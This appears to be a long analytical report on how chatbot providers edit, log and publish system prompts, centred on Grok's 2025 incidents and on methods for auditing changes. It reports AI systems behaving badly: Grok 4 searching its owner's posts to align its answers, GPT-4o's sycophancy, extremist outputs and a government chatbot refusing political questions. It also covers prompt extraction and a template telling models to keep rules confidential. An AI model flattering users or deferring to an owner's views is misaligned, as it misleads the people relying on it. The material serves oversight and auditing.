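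Usage during the week in November when Fable 5.2 led the field could show whether capability still affects which chatbot people choose. If Anthropic gained coding work that week but its share of everyday conversations didn't move, capability has stopped mattering for ordinary questions, and O'Reilly's first step holds for that part of the market. If its everyday share also rose, people still notice a few points on an index, or at least respond to the publicity around them. One week is short, so it would take several such episodes to be confident.

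To test for lock-in, a provider could let a random group of users import their memory from a rival's product with one click, then compare the share who stay with the share in a group without the option. A large difference would mean that saved context had been keeping people with a chatbot, whatever they thought of the company's values.

Outsiders can run the cheapest test themselves by collecting votes on pairs of answers, as LMArena does, but including contested political questions and showing half the voters which company's chatbot wrote each answer. Votes from the blind half would measure which slant and tone people prefer. The difference between the two halves would measure how much the company's name and owner affect those preferences. It would also help to record each voter's politics and usual chatbot, because companies aren't yet competing on a preference if it affects how people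 vote but not which chatbot they use.

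## Tracing and controlling changes to a chatbot's instructions

To measure how users react to an editorial change, researchers first have to establish that the provider made one, and when. This is hard from outside because a chatbot's answers vary by chance, companies replace models often, and most providers don't announce edits to their system prompts. Grok is the best-documented case. Its answers caused several public scandals in 2025, xAI explained most of them, and since May of that year the company has posted Grok's prompts on GitHub, where anyone can see the dated edits. Outsiders still don't know who ordered most of the changes.

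### February 2025: the instruction to ignore critical sources

Within a week of Grok 3's release, users on X noticed an instruction in its system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Grok had been naming Musk as a leading source of misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the edit. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as saying that an employee had made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He also said the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture, and that "Elon was not involved at any point". xAI removed the instruction after users complained.

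Outsiders could confirm the prompt's text because xAI let users read it, but they had only Babuschkin's word about who wrote it. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) adds that xAI's review reportedly missed the edit before a larger update went live. If so, reviewers could also have stopped it. xAI had openly patched the prompt days earlier, after Grok said that Musk and Trump deserved the death penalty, so it was not in itself unusual for xAI to edit the prompt to change what Grok said about the two men.

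Removing the line didn't permanently restore the old answers. When The Decoder asked again in April who spread the most misinformation on X, both Grok 2 and Grok 3 answered that it was hard to say, even after follow-up questions. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), xAI maintained that the prompt hadn't changed. The outlet suspected further training or some other control on the output. Different search results could also explain the answers, though chance is unlikely because both models responded this way to several phrasings. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked xAI to disclose such controls too.

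### May 2025: South Africa

For several hours on 14 May 2025, Grok's answers on X about unrelated subjects brought up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right claim that Musk has often amplified. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that asked for a player's statistics and got them, followed by a monologue about attacks on white farmers.

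xAI responded late the next day. It stated that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot on X at about 3:15 in the morning, Pacific time, and had circumvented the company's code review to do it. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* lists the three measures xAI promised:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub.
- It would add checks so that employees couldn't change the prompt without review.
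- It would set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

Grok's strange replies were public, so nobody disputed what it had done, although many were later deleted. The wording of the edit is less certain. Grok gave the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci what it presented as its new instructions, but chatbots can make such text up. xAI said only that the edit directed "a specific response on a political topic", and did not name the person responsible.

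A day after the edit, Grok also cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggests that an instruction to distrust "mainstream narratives" on one subject may also have affected Grok's answers on the other. xAI did not clarify whether the two incidents were connected.

### July 2025: the public edits and the hidden ones

In June 2025, Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media", and on 4 July he announced that xAI had significantly improved Grok. The table combines Neumann and colleagues' excerpts from the public log, news reports of the log, and xAI's later disclosures.

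| July 2025 | What changed | Where it is recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 6th, 7:01 pm Eastern | Added: "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", and don't shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they are well substantiated | Public log |
| 7th, about 11 pm Pacific | A code update attached a set of old instructions to the prompt of Grok's bot on X | xAI's statement |
| 8th, about 3:13 pm Pacific | xAI switched the bot off on X, and later deleted the old instructions | xAI's statement |
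| 8th to 9th | Deleted: the "politically incorrect" line | Public log |
| 12th | Added: "Your response can be politically incorrect as long as it is well substantiated" | Public log |
| 15th | Deleted: a line about dry humour, vulgarity and never parroting "the crap from context". Added: answers must come from "independent analysis", not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or past versions of Grok | Public log |

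On 8 July Grok praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". The most obvious possible cause was xAI's 6 July edit to Grok's instructions, which The Verge had just reported in *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*. The programmer Simon Willison also writes in *14 posts tagged “grok”* that his best guess was the edited lines.

xAI then blamed different text. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces the three lines it identified. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and "keep it engaging". In a thread full of extremist posts, the second and third instructions would lead Grok to sound like an extremist. xAI found the lines by ablation, which means removing instructions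 one at a time and checking whether the behaviour goes away.

Willison (2025) pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending people did not appear in the history of the published prompts. Two months after xAI promised to publish its prompts, the public log therefore lacked text that xAI itself blamed for its worst failure. Staff updated the repository by hand, and the old instructions had entered through code.

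Outsiders can check part of xAI's account. The full statement, reproduced on the Dutch page *Groks instructies*, lists all the text the update attached, including an instruction not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that a prompt from two months earlier contained much the same instruction, so at least some of the text was probably old, as xAI claimed.

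This explanation doesn't account for everything. Grok had already posted antisemitic stereotypes about Hollywood executives before xAI published the 6 July lines, more than a day before the code update. Those lines could have been in use before they were published, or the model may have been prone to produce such material without them. Willison quotes the developer Ian Bicking, who doubted that a prompt edit was enough, because a small change to the prompt can't push other companies' models into Nazism.

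xAI did not disclose who made the code update or whether anyone had reviewed it. Nor did it call the update unauthorised. (Neumann and colleagues attach that word to July, but xAI used it about May.) Quiroz-Gutierrez found it unclear whether Musk was driving the public edits.

### Grok 4 looks up its owner's opinions

Grok 4 replaced Grok 3 on 9 July, and users who read its visible reasoning soon noticed that it sometimes searched for Elon Musk's posts before answering. When a user asked about the conflict in the Middle East, it searched X for "from:elonmusk (Israel OR Palestine OR Hamas OR Gaza)". In *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025), the news agency AFP reported a similar result for a question about colonising Mars. A question about the best type of mango didn't set off such a search, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's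 views*.

No published instruction told Grok to search for xAI's or Musk's views. xAI explained that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own and, knowing that xAI had built it, looked up what the company or Musk had said "to align itself with the company" (quoted in Willison 2025). xAI's fix was the "independent analysis" line of 15 July. The explanation is believable because the searches were visible, and if it is right, nobody had to order the behaviour. But outsiders can't check whether something in Grok 4's training encouraged it. Anyone who read only the log of edits would also have missed the problem, because no edit preceded it.

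### The New York Times replays old prompts

The New York Times used the published prompts for a more systematic comparison, which The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes. Reporters used Grok's developer interface to ask it 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. They repeated the questions with system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. If the model stays the same, any consistent difference between the answers must come from the prompt.

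One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Grok declined to answer without "neutral statistics" when given the prompt of 16 May, but named the left when given the prompt of 6 July.

By 11 July the edits had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, mainly those on government and the economy. About a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to a passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* adds that xAI's first fix after the MechaHitler posts moved the answers markedly left, and that xAI reversed it within days. xAI probably didn't want either leftward shift, since it is hard to predict how a sentence about being "politically incorrect" will affect the answers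 to forty different questions.

The Times also tested a version of Grok for businesses that runs without the public prompt, and found it much more neutral. This is good evidence that the public prompt caused much of the slant on X, but weaker evidence of what users saw on a particular day, because the method can only replay prompts that somebody has published or saved and can't recreate the thread a user was replying to. The dates are also uncertain. The Times says the "politically incorrect" permission returned on 15 July, while Neumann and colleagues say 12 July, possibly because xAI keeps separate prompt files for different products.

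The strongest public evidence of Musk's own influence is a change in Grok's answer about the greatest threat to Western civilisation. Grok first told a user that it was misinformation and disinformation. Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer became low fertility rates, one of his regular themes (WBUR, 2025). Who wrote the edit is still unknown, but the new answer was apparently the one Musk wanted.

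### Gemini, GPT-4o and America.gov

Google had a comparable failure in February 2024. Gemini generated images of people of several races in Nazi-era German uniforms, and Google suspended its ability to generate images of people. The company explained that it had tuned the feature to show a range of people and had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. "Tuned" could refer to training, to a prompt or to software that rewrites requests, so outsiders couldn't tell from the explanation which layer had failed.

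The sycophancy of GPT-4o in April 2025 came from training, but OpenAI's first response was a prompt edit. Neumann and colleagues quote its account of using "updates to the system prompt to mitigate much of the negative impact quickly". OpenAI then restored the previous version of the model. For a short time, users had the retrained model with a corrective prompt. Anyone who compared answers from that week would have seen the effects of both changes and might have mistaken them for a single change.

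America.gov is the hardest of the three to diagnose. The Trump administration launched this chatbot for government services on 29 September 2026, using models from Google and xAI. At first it answered that Joe Biden had won the 2020 election. *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) reports that the chatbot began refusing "political questions" while Trump was still speaking at the launch event. When CNN's fact-checker Daniel Dale repeated his questions the next day, it refused to answer on many topics, according to *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (Raw Story, 2026).

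The refusals weren't consistent, though. Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, got a refusal at about 9:15 on the morning of 30 September, while the chatbot told a colleague in Arkansas that Biden had won. By that afternoon, it was answering Lotz again too. Dale reported refusals about inflation, but on the same day the chatbot told AFP that official data didn't support the "worst inflation ever", according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026).

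Experts who spoke to Lotz offered several innocent explanations. The question may be close to the limit of what the model treats as too political, so whether it answers is a matter of chance. The two models may draw the line in different places. The site may also serve stored answers for up to two hours. The White House said only that it would keep updating the service, and the agency that Lotz asked about its guardrails did not immediately reply. Several newsrooms got similar refusals on several topics within hours, so someone probably did tighten the instructions or filters on the first day, and the other causes would explain why the results were inconsistent. A dated log of changes would have shown whether this guess is right.

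### How to find out why the answers changed

These cases suggest the following procedure for a journalist, a buyer or an evaluator.

1. **Save the evidence.** Record the exact question, the full answer, the time, the surface, the subscription plan and any earlier messages. Providers and platforms sometimes delete embarrassing answers.

2. **Repeat the question in fresh chats.** Suppose a chatbot has always refused a question half the time. One answer on Tuesday followed by one refusal on Wednesday then has a 25% chance of occurring with no change at all. Ten answers followed by ten refusals would happen about once in a million tries. This assumes independent answers, so on a service that stores them for two hours, space the repeats further apart or vary the wording.

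3. **Compare surfaces.** Put the question to the web app, the social network account and the developer interface. If only one has changed, the cause is probably its prompt, filter or sources. In July 2025, xAI reported that only the bot on X was affected. If all of them have changed, suspect the model.

4. **Find the time of the change, then read the log.** A sudden change between model releases suggests an edit to the prompt, the code or a filter. Check what else happened that day, because PolitiFact has Grok 4 replacing Grok 3 on 9 July, in the middle of the prompt edits. If staff update the log by hand, its timestamps give the time of publication, and the edit may have gone live earlier.

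5. **Replay the old and new prompts on one model.** If the difference appears again, take the changed lines out one at a time to find the one responsible. *Don't Change My View*, a 2025 paper on auditing ideological bias, similarly used Grok 4's deployed prompt as the baseline for an experiment. If the difference does not appear, the cause lies elsewhere, or the published prompt is incomplete.

6. **Test the sources.** Ask with search switched off, if the product allows it, and compare the pages it cites before and after. Read the visible reasoning as well, since that is where users found the searches for Musk's opinions.

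7. **Test for retraining.** Keep the prompt and questions fixed and change the model version.

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) shows why the last step needs whole conversations. It compared Grok 3 in February 2026 with Grok 4.3 in July, using the same scripted conversations about abortion and the same grader model. When the simulated user was strongly liberal, the share of replies that took a position rose from 4% to 34% in the first turn but fell from 56% to 30% in the third. Checking only first replies or only third replies would therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether Grok had become more willing to take sides.

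Asking a chatbot about its instructions can at best produce a lead, as it may have in May 2025. America.gov's chatbot told Axios it could not share its internal instructions.

None of these steps can identify who asked for a change. That takes records from inside the company, or a public remark like Musk's.

### Controls that would have stopped each change

A provider can prevent most unapproved changes with ordinary software practices. Every prompt should have a named employee responsible for it, and a second person should approve each edit. The deployment system has to enforce this approval, because xAI had a review process in May 2025 and someone bypassed it. The reviewer should also see the complete text that reaches the model. A reviewer who had checked only the published prompt file on 7 July would have found nothing wrong, because the code added the old instructions later.

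Tests before release should include contested questions, unrelated questions and realistic conversations. Almost any such test would have caught the South Africa edit, including one about baseball. Catching the July failure would have required test threads that contained extremist posts. xAI's statement describes tests of the bot's prompt against the range of personas on X, so either xAI didn't run those tests on the code update or they weren't good enough. After the incident, xAI simulated the threads that had gone wrong.

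A log should give the date, text, author, approver and reason for each edit. Developers often leave out the reason. *Prompting in the Wild* (2024), a study of prompt changes in software repositories, found that some of the notes developers attach to their edits are general and give little information about purpose. Reasons also matter for edits that attract less attention. Neumann and colleagues found that Anthropic allowed some sexual or violent themes in Claude's creative writing, then within months prohibited graphic content of that kind. Its published prompts show the new rule, but a novelist who uses Claude would also want to know why it changed.

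Rollback means quickly restoring the last good version. It should cover the model, sources and filters as well as the prompt, or the chatbot may still answer differently after the provider restores the prompt. Providers also need to delete old instructions so that an update can't bring them back. Rollback only helps once somebody notices the problem. In July 2025, xAI's faulty update stayed live for 16 hours, two months after the company had promised round-the-clock monitoring.

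| Incident | Control most likely to have stopped it | Control that would probably have missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | A second reviewer who reads every line | Review of a large update as a whole |
| Grok, 14 May 2025 | A system that rejects unapproved edits, or any basic test | A written review policy that staff can bypass |
| Grok, 7 July 2025 | Tests of the complete prompt in hostile threads | Review of the public prompt file |
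| Grok 4's searches for Musk | Tests of the new model on contested questions, with its reasoning visible | Any control on prompt edits |
| Gemini's images, 2024 | Tests with historical requests | Tests only with generic requests |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | A test for sycophancy that can block a release | Users' thumbs-up ratings |
| America.gov, September 2026 | A rule on political questions, agreed and tested before launch | Edits in response to news coverage |

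### When the owner asks for the change

Most of these controls depend on the person who wants an edit having less power than the person who checks it. They work against an employee who is careless or acting alone. When the owner requests an edit, the named employee and the second reviewer both work for the owner, and their approval makes the edit authorised. Tests don't help much either, since the owner can decide what counts as a pass. If the owner wants Grok to name low fertility as the greatest threat to civilisation, Grok can pass the test by giving that answer. Rollback also lets the company undo a correction, so it can work in the owner's favour.

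A provider therefore needs a separate rule for requests from its owner. It could require the owner to make them in writing, through the same queue as everyone else, and to propose a general rule instead of the answer to one question. "Fix that by morning" would meet neither requirement. Reviewers could then replace the names in the proposed rule and ask whether the provider would still adopt it. The instruction of February 2025 fails this test, because xAI is unlikely to have told Grok to ignore every source that accuses Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, of spreading misinformation. The log should mark the edit as the owner's request, and someone the owner can't easily dismiss should have the power to refuse it. At most companies, that would mean independent directors or an outside body.

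An owner can abolish a rule like this too, so an automatic log is the control most likely to survive. Willison recommended in July 2025 that xAI's public repository update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. An owner who wanted to hide an edit would then have to order staff to disable the updates, and more people would know about it. The owner could still get the same result by changing the model's training or its choice of sources, which a prompt log doesn't record. Business customers can protect themselves a little by asking the chatbot the same set of contested questions every week, whatever the log shows.

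## Publishing a system prompt and checking what it leaves out

A public log of prompt edits helps outsiders only if the provider keeps it complete and current, and most providers don't keep one. Anthropic has published the prompts of its Claude apps since August 2024. ITPro's *Anthropic wants to demystify the inner workings of its Claude AI models* reported that experts welcomed the step and saw it as an attempt to gain an advantage over competitors such as OpenAI. xAI began publishing Grok's prompts in May 2025, after the South Africa incident. Six months later, the Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, found no such disclosure at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. In April 2026 Willison described Anthropic as the only major lab that publishes the prompts of its consumer chatbots.

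### What each provider discloses

The entries for Google, Meta and the Chinese companies rest mainly on the November 2025 comparison. The others draw on records from 2026.

| Product | Text of the prompt | Tool instructions | Dated versions | Reasons for changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude apps (Anthropic) | Full text of one version, for some chats with search off | No | Yes, back to July 2024 | Rarely |
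| Grok (xAI) | Full text for several surfaces, last updated in November 2025 | Some, such as when not to search | Yes, on GitHub | Sometimes, in posts on X |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | None, but the Model Spec describes the intended behaviour | No | Model Spec only | For some changes |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | None known, but Microsoft has a behaviour document | None known | None known | None known |
| Gemini (Google) | None | No | No | No |
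| Meta's assistant | None, but Meta has promised a behaviour document | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek, Qwen (Alibaba), GLM (Z.ai) | None | No | No | No |

Anthropic publishes the most, but it leaves out the prompts for Claude Code and for Cowork, its agent for office work. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, also found a gap in the app prompts that Anthropic does publish. The prompt for Claude Fable 5 had a passage on ending conversations with abusive users. Anthropic dropped the passage from the published prompt for Fable 5.1, but the model could still produce detailed rules for ending a chat. According to the model's output, the app adds those rules after the core prompt, in separate blocks that depend on which features are on. Other blocks cover memory, file creation, and web search and citations.

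A model's account of its instructions needs confirmation, but this one fits Willison's observation in April that the published prompts leave out the descriptions of Claude's tools. For a question about rent control, the guidelines on search and citation may well matter more than anything in the published core of the prompt.

Readers can also fail to notice that anything is missing. One version of Anthropic's index page mentions that some chats use prompts the company doesn't publish. Another version lacks that sentence, and someone who read only that version could easily mistake the published text for the whole prompt.

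xAI's repository was once broader. In November 2025 it covered Grok 4 on the web and X, Grok 3, the Grok bot on X and a feature that explains posts, according to the Future of Life Institute. It even included the text that xAI inserts ahead of developers' own prompts. But in September 2026, xAI's GitHub page still gave 18 November 2025 as the date of the repository's last update, although the company had updated three of its other repositories that month. xAI had introduced Grok 4.6 on 14 August. It is possible that xAI left every prompt alone for ten months. Given that it edited them several times in one week in July 2025, it's more likely that the repository no longer matches the product.

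OpenAI explains its intentions at length but discloses little of what ChatGPT receives. The Model Spec runs to about 28,000 words, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), but nobody can work out from it what ChatGPT's prompt contained on a given day. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to apply one principle to all its products. OpenAI discloses less than Anthropic about its chatbot's prompt but more about its coding tool's. It publishes the instructions for Codex, including an April 2026 line that bans talk of goblins, raccoons and pigeons unless they are relevant, while Anthropic does not publish the Claude Code prompt.

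Microsoft publishes suggested prompts for developers on its Azure platform. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) quotes one that tells the model to decline to discuss its rules because they are "confidential and permanent". Developers who use this template will therefore hide their own prompts from users. Neither the templates nor Microsoft's behaviour document shows the system prompt that Microsoft gives its own Copilot.

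Google, xAI, Mistral and the three Chinese companies had no detailed behaviour document by June 2026, according to the *AI Safety Index*. Meta has committed to publishing one that covers honesty, refusals and values, and to reporting how well its models follow it. DeepSeek and Alibaba do release models that anyone can download and run without the app's prompt. Running them this way reveals a good deal about the training but nothing about what the app adds.

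### What the transparency scores measure

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The average was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. The average may have fallen partly because the team rewrote many indicators and had to gather the evidence itself for six companies, but some companies also stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before.

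The system prompt accounts for one of the 100 points, and a change log and a versioning protocol for the model account for two more. A buyer can therefore learn almost nothing about editorial disclosure from the total. xAI tied for last even though it had a public prompt repository and OpenAI didn't. The *AI Safety Index* has the same weakness. It gives Google a B− for information sharing, the same grade as OpenAI, although Google has neither a published prompt nor a behaviour document.

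Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, which records the evidence behind the company's score, gives xAI zero on all 20 indicators concerning training data. Political slant can come from training data, so people who read Grok's prompts could see some of xAI's editorial choices but not the ones it made about training data.

Five large companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) ranked in the middle of the index. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to earn a high one. The top three companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses. Business buyers may reward openness more than consumers do, although a supplier of office software also has fewer contested answers to defend.

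### Choosing what to publish

Renée DiResta, who writes about propaganda, published the essay *We're all trying to find the guy who did this* in May 2025, just after Grok's South Africa posts. She argues that owners will always build values into their models, so the aim should be to make those values visible. She asks for system prompts with a version history, audit trails of outputs, and disclosure whenever a company manually adjusts a model after a news story, a regulator's inquiry or an executive's decision. The last request would cover edits to training, sources and filters as well as the prompt.

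A provider that accepts this case has to decide between publishing the full text and a summary. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT's study mode in July 2025, it summarised the instructions as encouraging active participation and managing cognitive load, among other things. Willison obtained what is probably the full text, which contains details a parent or teacher might want to know, such as an instruction to suit explanations to a tenth-grader if the student doesn't give a level. Testers also need the full text so they can run it through a model and see how the model behaves. The full text is long and few users will read it, so it makes sense to publish a summary as well.

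The consumer app's system prompt is the obvious one to publish first, but developers also depend on text they can't see. In August 2025 Willison found that GPT-5 knew the current date when he used it through the developer interface, even though he hadn't supplied it. The hidden text remained when he added his own instruction to speak French. A company that builds a housing adviser on such a model is responsible for replies that depend partly on instructions it has never read. A provider that won't publish everything can at least list every app and developer interface, along with every block of prompt text, and mark what it is withholding.

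The safest rule on timing is automatic publication, which Willison recommended to xAI. Providers often test several versions at once, and Anthropic's phrase "used in some chats" suggests that it has more than one in use. A provider with several versions in use should publish each one with its rough share of conversations, or users can't know which one they got. An urgent security fix might reasonably stay private for a few days, as long as the log later shows the true start date.

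Even Anthropic falls short in explaining its changes. Fable 5.1's prompt gained a long section that forbids reproducing song lyrics, within days of news that Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell were suing the company. Willison doubts the timing is a coincidence, but he had to guess. The same update dropped rules, meant to prevent emotional dependence, that discouraged Claude from thanking users for reaching out and from inviting them to keep talking. Training may now cover this, or Anthropic may want longer conversations. These explanations have very different implications for users, and the published text doesn't show which is right.

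A company in the middle of a lawsuit won't want to give the lawsuit as its reason in a public log, but it could give a broad category, such as legal risk, safety, answer quality, a request from the owner, or a rule that training has made redundant. Sometimes the prompt already includes the reason. The prompt for Claude Opus 5 has a note on how American export controls interrupted access to two Claude models in June 2026, with the explanation that Claude needs the note because the events came after its training data ends.

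Some material should stay private. Passwords and internal addresses don't belong in a prompt at all, and a user's stored memories belong only to that user. The thresholds that trigger a check for weapons or fraud may also be worth hiding. Providers have no comparable reason to hide instructions about political stance, preferred or blocked sources, named people and companies, or advertisers. When a provider cuts something, it should mark the gap with a label such as "fraud detection, about 200 words".

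### Objections to publication

Providers justify keeping system prompts secret mainly by citing security and commercial value. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) lists three reasons: to protect proprietary information, to make it harder for attackers to manipulate the model or extract its prompt, and to preserve safety rules. Prompts can also contain configuration details and user roles that would help an attacker.

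Secrecy gives weak protection, though, because many prompts become public anyway. *Prompt Governance?* reviews some research that reports good results from defensive instructions, but also studies that report consistently high extraction rates across models and methods, even with filters in place. Training documents can also leak, as when Richard Weiss published a text of about 14,000 tokens on Claude's character that came from Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic confirmed was authentic. Determined attackers and rival companies can often obtain a prompt, so secrecy mostly keeps it from ordinary users, who won't try to extract it.

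Imitation by rivals is a more reasonable worry. Study mode was a product feature made from a prompt, and a competitor could copy that prompt in an afternoon. But a prompt's effects often change with the model, the subject and small differences in phrasing, so a rival that used the same words might not get the same behaviour. Anthropic has published prompts for more than two years and hadn't stopped by September 2026, so it presumably considers the risk acceptable.

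Users might also exploit the exact wording of a rule. Fable 5.1's prompt allows Claude to quote poems first published before 1929, which gives people a reason to claim that a newer poem is older. Anthropic anticipated this and instructs Claude to rely on its own knowledge of the poem's date, not the user's claim. Publishing a rule written this way does little to weaken it. Prompts leak often, so a rule that works only while it is secret is fragile anyway.

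A harder objection to answer is that a provider can publish an attractive core prompt and put the controversial instructions in a tool block, an unlisted surface or the training. When xAI announced its repository, DiResta worried that it might be "transparency theater that ends quickly if it embarrasses Elon". Later events fit her worry fairly well. The public log lacked the instructions that xAI blamed for the MechaHitler posts, and the updates appear to have stopped after six months. No public evidence shows that embarrassment was the reason, and neglect would explain the lack of updates just as well.

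Even so, partial publication is better than none, because it gives outsiders a record they can check and dispute. Users noticed the missing Grok instructions in July 2025 only because they could compare xAI's statement with a published history. Willison noticed the unpublished block on ending conversations because the rule had disappeared from the published text. But a buyer or regulator may treat an incomplete record as complete and stop looking for omissions.

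### How much of an answer depends on the prompt

Publishing system prompts matters little if they barely affect what users see. The New York Times tested Grok's old prompts and found that they can shift political answers. In 2025, Neumann and colleagues measured the effect of a much smaller change in six models from 2024. They told each model that the user belonged to one of 50 groups, such as socialists, Christians, union leaders or pregnant women, either in the system prompt or in the user's own message. They then asked for 200 words on each of the 50 groups. This produced 2,500 descriptions per model for each placement, and a separate program scored how negative each description was.

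For each group, the researchers took the gap between a model's most negative and least negative descriptions across all audiences. If a model's descriptions of centrists ranged from 0.1 for one audience to 0.6 for another, the gap would be 0.5. They then averaged these gaps over the 50 groups. The table shows how much larger the average gap was when the identity was in the system prompt.

| Provider | Smaller model | Larger model |
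|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o) | −0.003 | 0.127 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.227 | 0.335 |
| Google (Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 0.062 | 0.197 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists "serve to maintain the status quo" when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, but described them as people who draw on ideas from both sides when the user stated this identity in their own message.

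In a second test, the models ranked four cases by priority in each of 40 scenarios, such as organ transplants and disaster relief. The researchers compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which equals 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. In the transplant example, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the cases A, C, B, D when the system prompt identified the user as Black, and A, B, C, D when the user's message did. Five of the six pairs are in the same order and one is reversed, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. For every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku, the rankings moved further from the baseline when the identity was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. When the prompt only hinted at the identity through habits and tastes, the larger models showed the opposite pattern.

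The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of position, although the title attributes these differences to it. The system prompt contained the user's identity and an instruction to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", while the user's message contained only the identity. The extra instruction could account for much of the effect. This makes the experiment more useful to someone reviewing prompts, because the instruction sounds like ordinary advice to be considerate, and a reviewer looking for political bias would probably approve it.

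Other instructions do much less than their wording suggests. *Prompt Governance?* narrowed 923 records to 287 papers that made distinct claims about what system-level instructions achieve. It sorted the claims under eight goals, including alignment with stated values, stability and security, and found both support and contradiction for each goal. Some papers report that explicit statements of values reduce unsafe answers. Others find that models forget instructions in long conversations, or sometimes follow a lower-priority instruction more reliably than a higher-priority one. Papers also disagree about whether long prompts work better than short ones. One paper says the effect of giving a model a persona "might largely be random".

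The review collects claims without weighing the experiments behind them, and it covers papers from 2022 to 2025, so many of the models are old. Two papers that seem to disagree may have tested different models on different tasks, and newer models may also follow instructions better. The practical warning applies however those disagreements are resolved. The researchers call it a "compliance illusion" when a prompt reads well and people assume that the model obeys it. A housing chatbot whose prompt requires it to present all sides might do so in its first reply but drift towards the user's opinion by the tenth. The researchers recommend that providers publish evaluations along with the prompt, keep dated versions and justify changes.

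### Why answers change when the prompt doesn't

In July 2025, users asked Grok 4 for its surname. It doesn't have one, so it searched the web and found a viral meme in which it had called itself MechaHitler. The problem arose because people were writing online about Grok's previous scandal, not because anyone had edited the prompt. xAI responded by adding an instruction not to trust outside sources about Grok's identity.

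A chatbot's answer about rent control can change while its system prompt stays the same, because a new study or a burst of campaigning changes the pages a search returns. Providers also replace models, and a new model may respond differently to an old instruction. They can also edit a tool block or a filter that isn't in the published text. Even the published text isn't entirely fixed, since Fable 5.1's prompt has a slot that the app fills with the current date and time.

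A small addition to a prompt can directly affect a model's answers. Fable 5.1's prompt illustrates its rule on copyrighted characters with a parent who wants a birthday banner showing a fast blue hedgehog. The sample answer declines to draw Sonic and offers "a grinning comet-tailed skateboarding axolotl". When Willison typed the parent's request into the app, he got the same axolotl in nearly the same words. This is an extreme case because he used the exact request, but it shows that a model can repeat an example from its prompt almost word for word. If a provider illustrated balance with a sample answer on rent control that put tenants' security first and housing supply second, many users who asked about the subject might get that order, and nothing in the prompt would look like a political instruction.

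### Checking a published prompt against the product

An outsider with a developer account and some time can test whether a published prompt matches the product. The procedure below assumes that the provider offers developers the same model.

1. Save the published text with its date and the list of surfaces it covers, and compare it with the previous version. Willison keeps a file for each model family on GitHub, which displays the differences line by line. He has an OpenAI model summarise them, because Claude's own prompt might colour its summary.

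2. Write the test questions. Some should target particular rules in the text, such as the one on lyrics. Others should cover contested subjects, and a few should be on neutral topics, in case an instruction is leaking into unrelated answers.

3. Put the published text into the system prompt field of the developer interface, fill in the date, turn off tools and ask the questions. Then repeat the questions with the field empty. The difference between the two runs is the effect of the text. Anthropic says its app prompt updates don't apply to its developer interface, so testers can add the text themselves. With a provider that inserts hidden text, as OpenAI apparently did for GPT-5, the empty run isn't really empty.

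4. Ask the same questions in the live product, in fresh chats with search and memory off. Repeat each one about 20 times in both places, and on each subscription plan that matters.

5. Compare rates, not single answers. Suppose the live product refuses a question 12 times out of 20 and the developer interface refuses it 3 times out of 20. If nothing really differed, a gap that wide would appear less than once in a hundred comparisons. With 40 questions, however, a one-in-a-hundred standard still gives about a one in three chance of at least one false alarm, so rerun any question that stands out.

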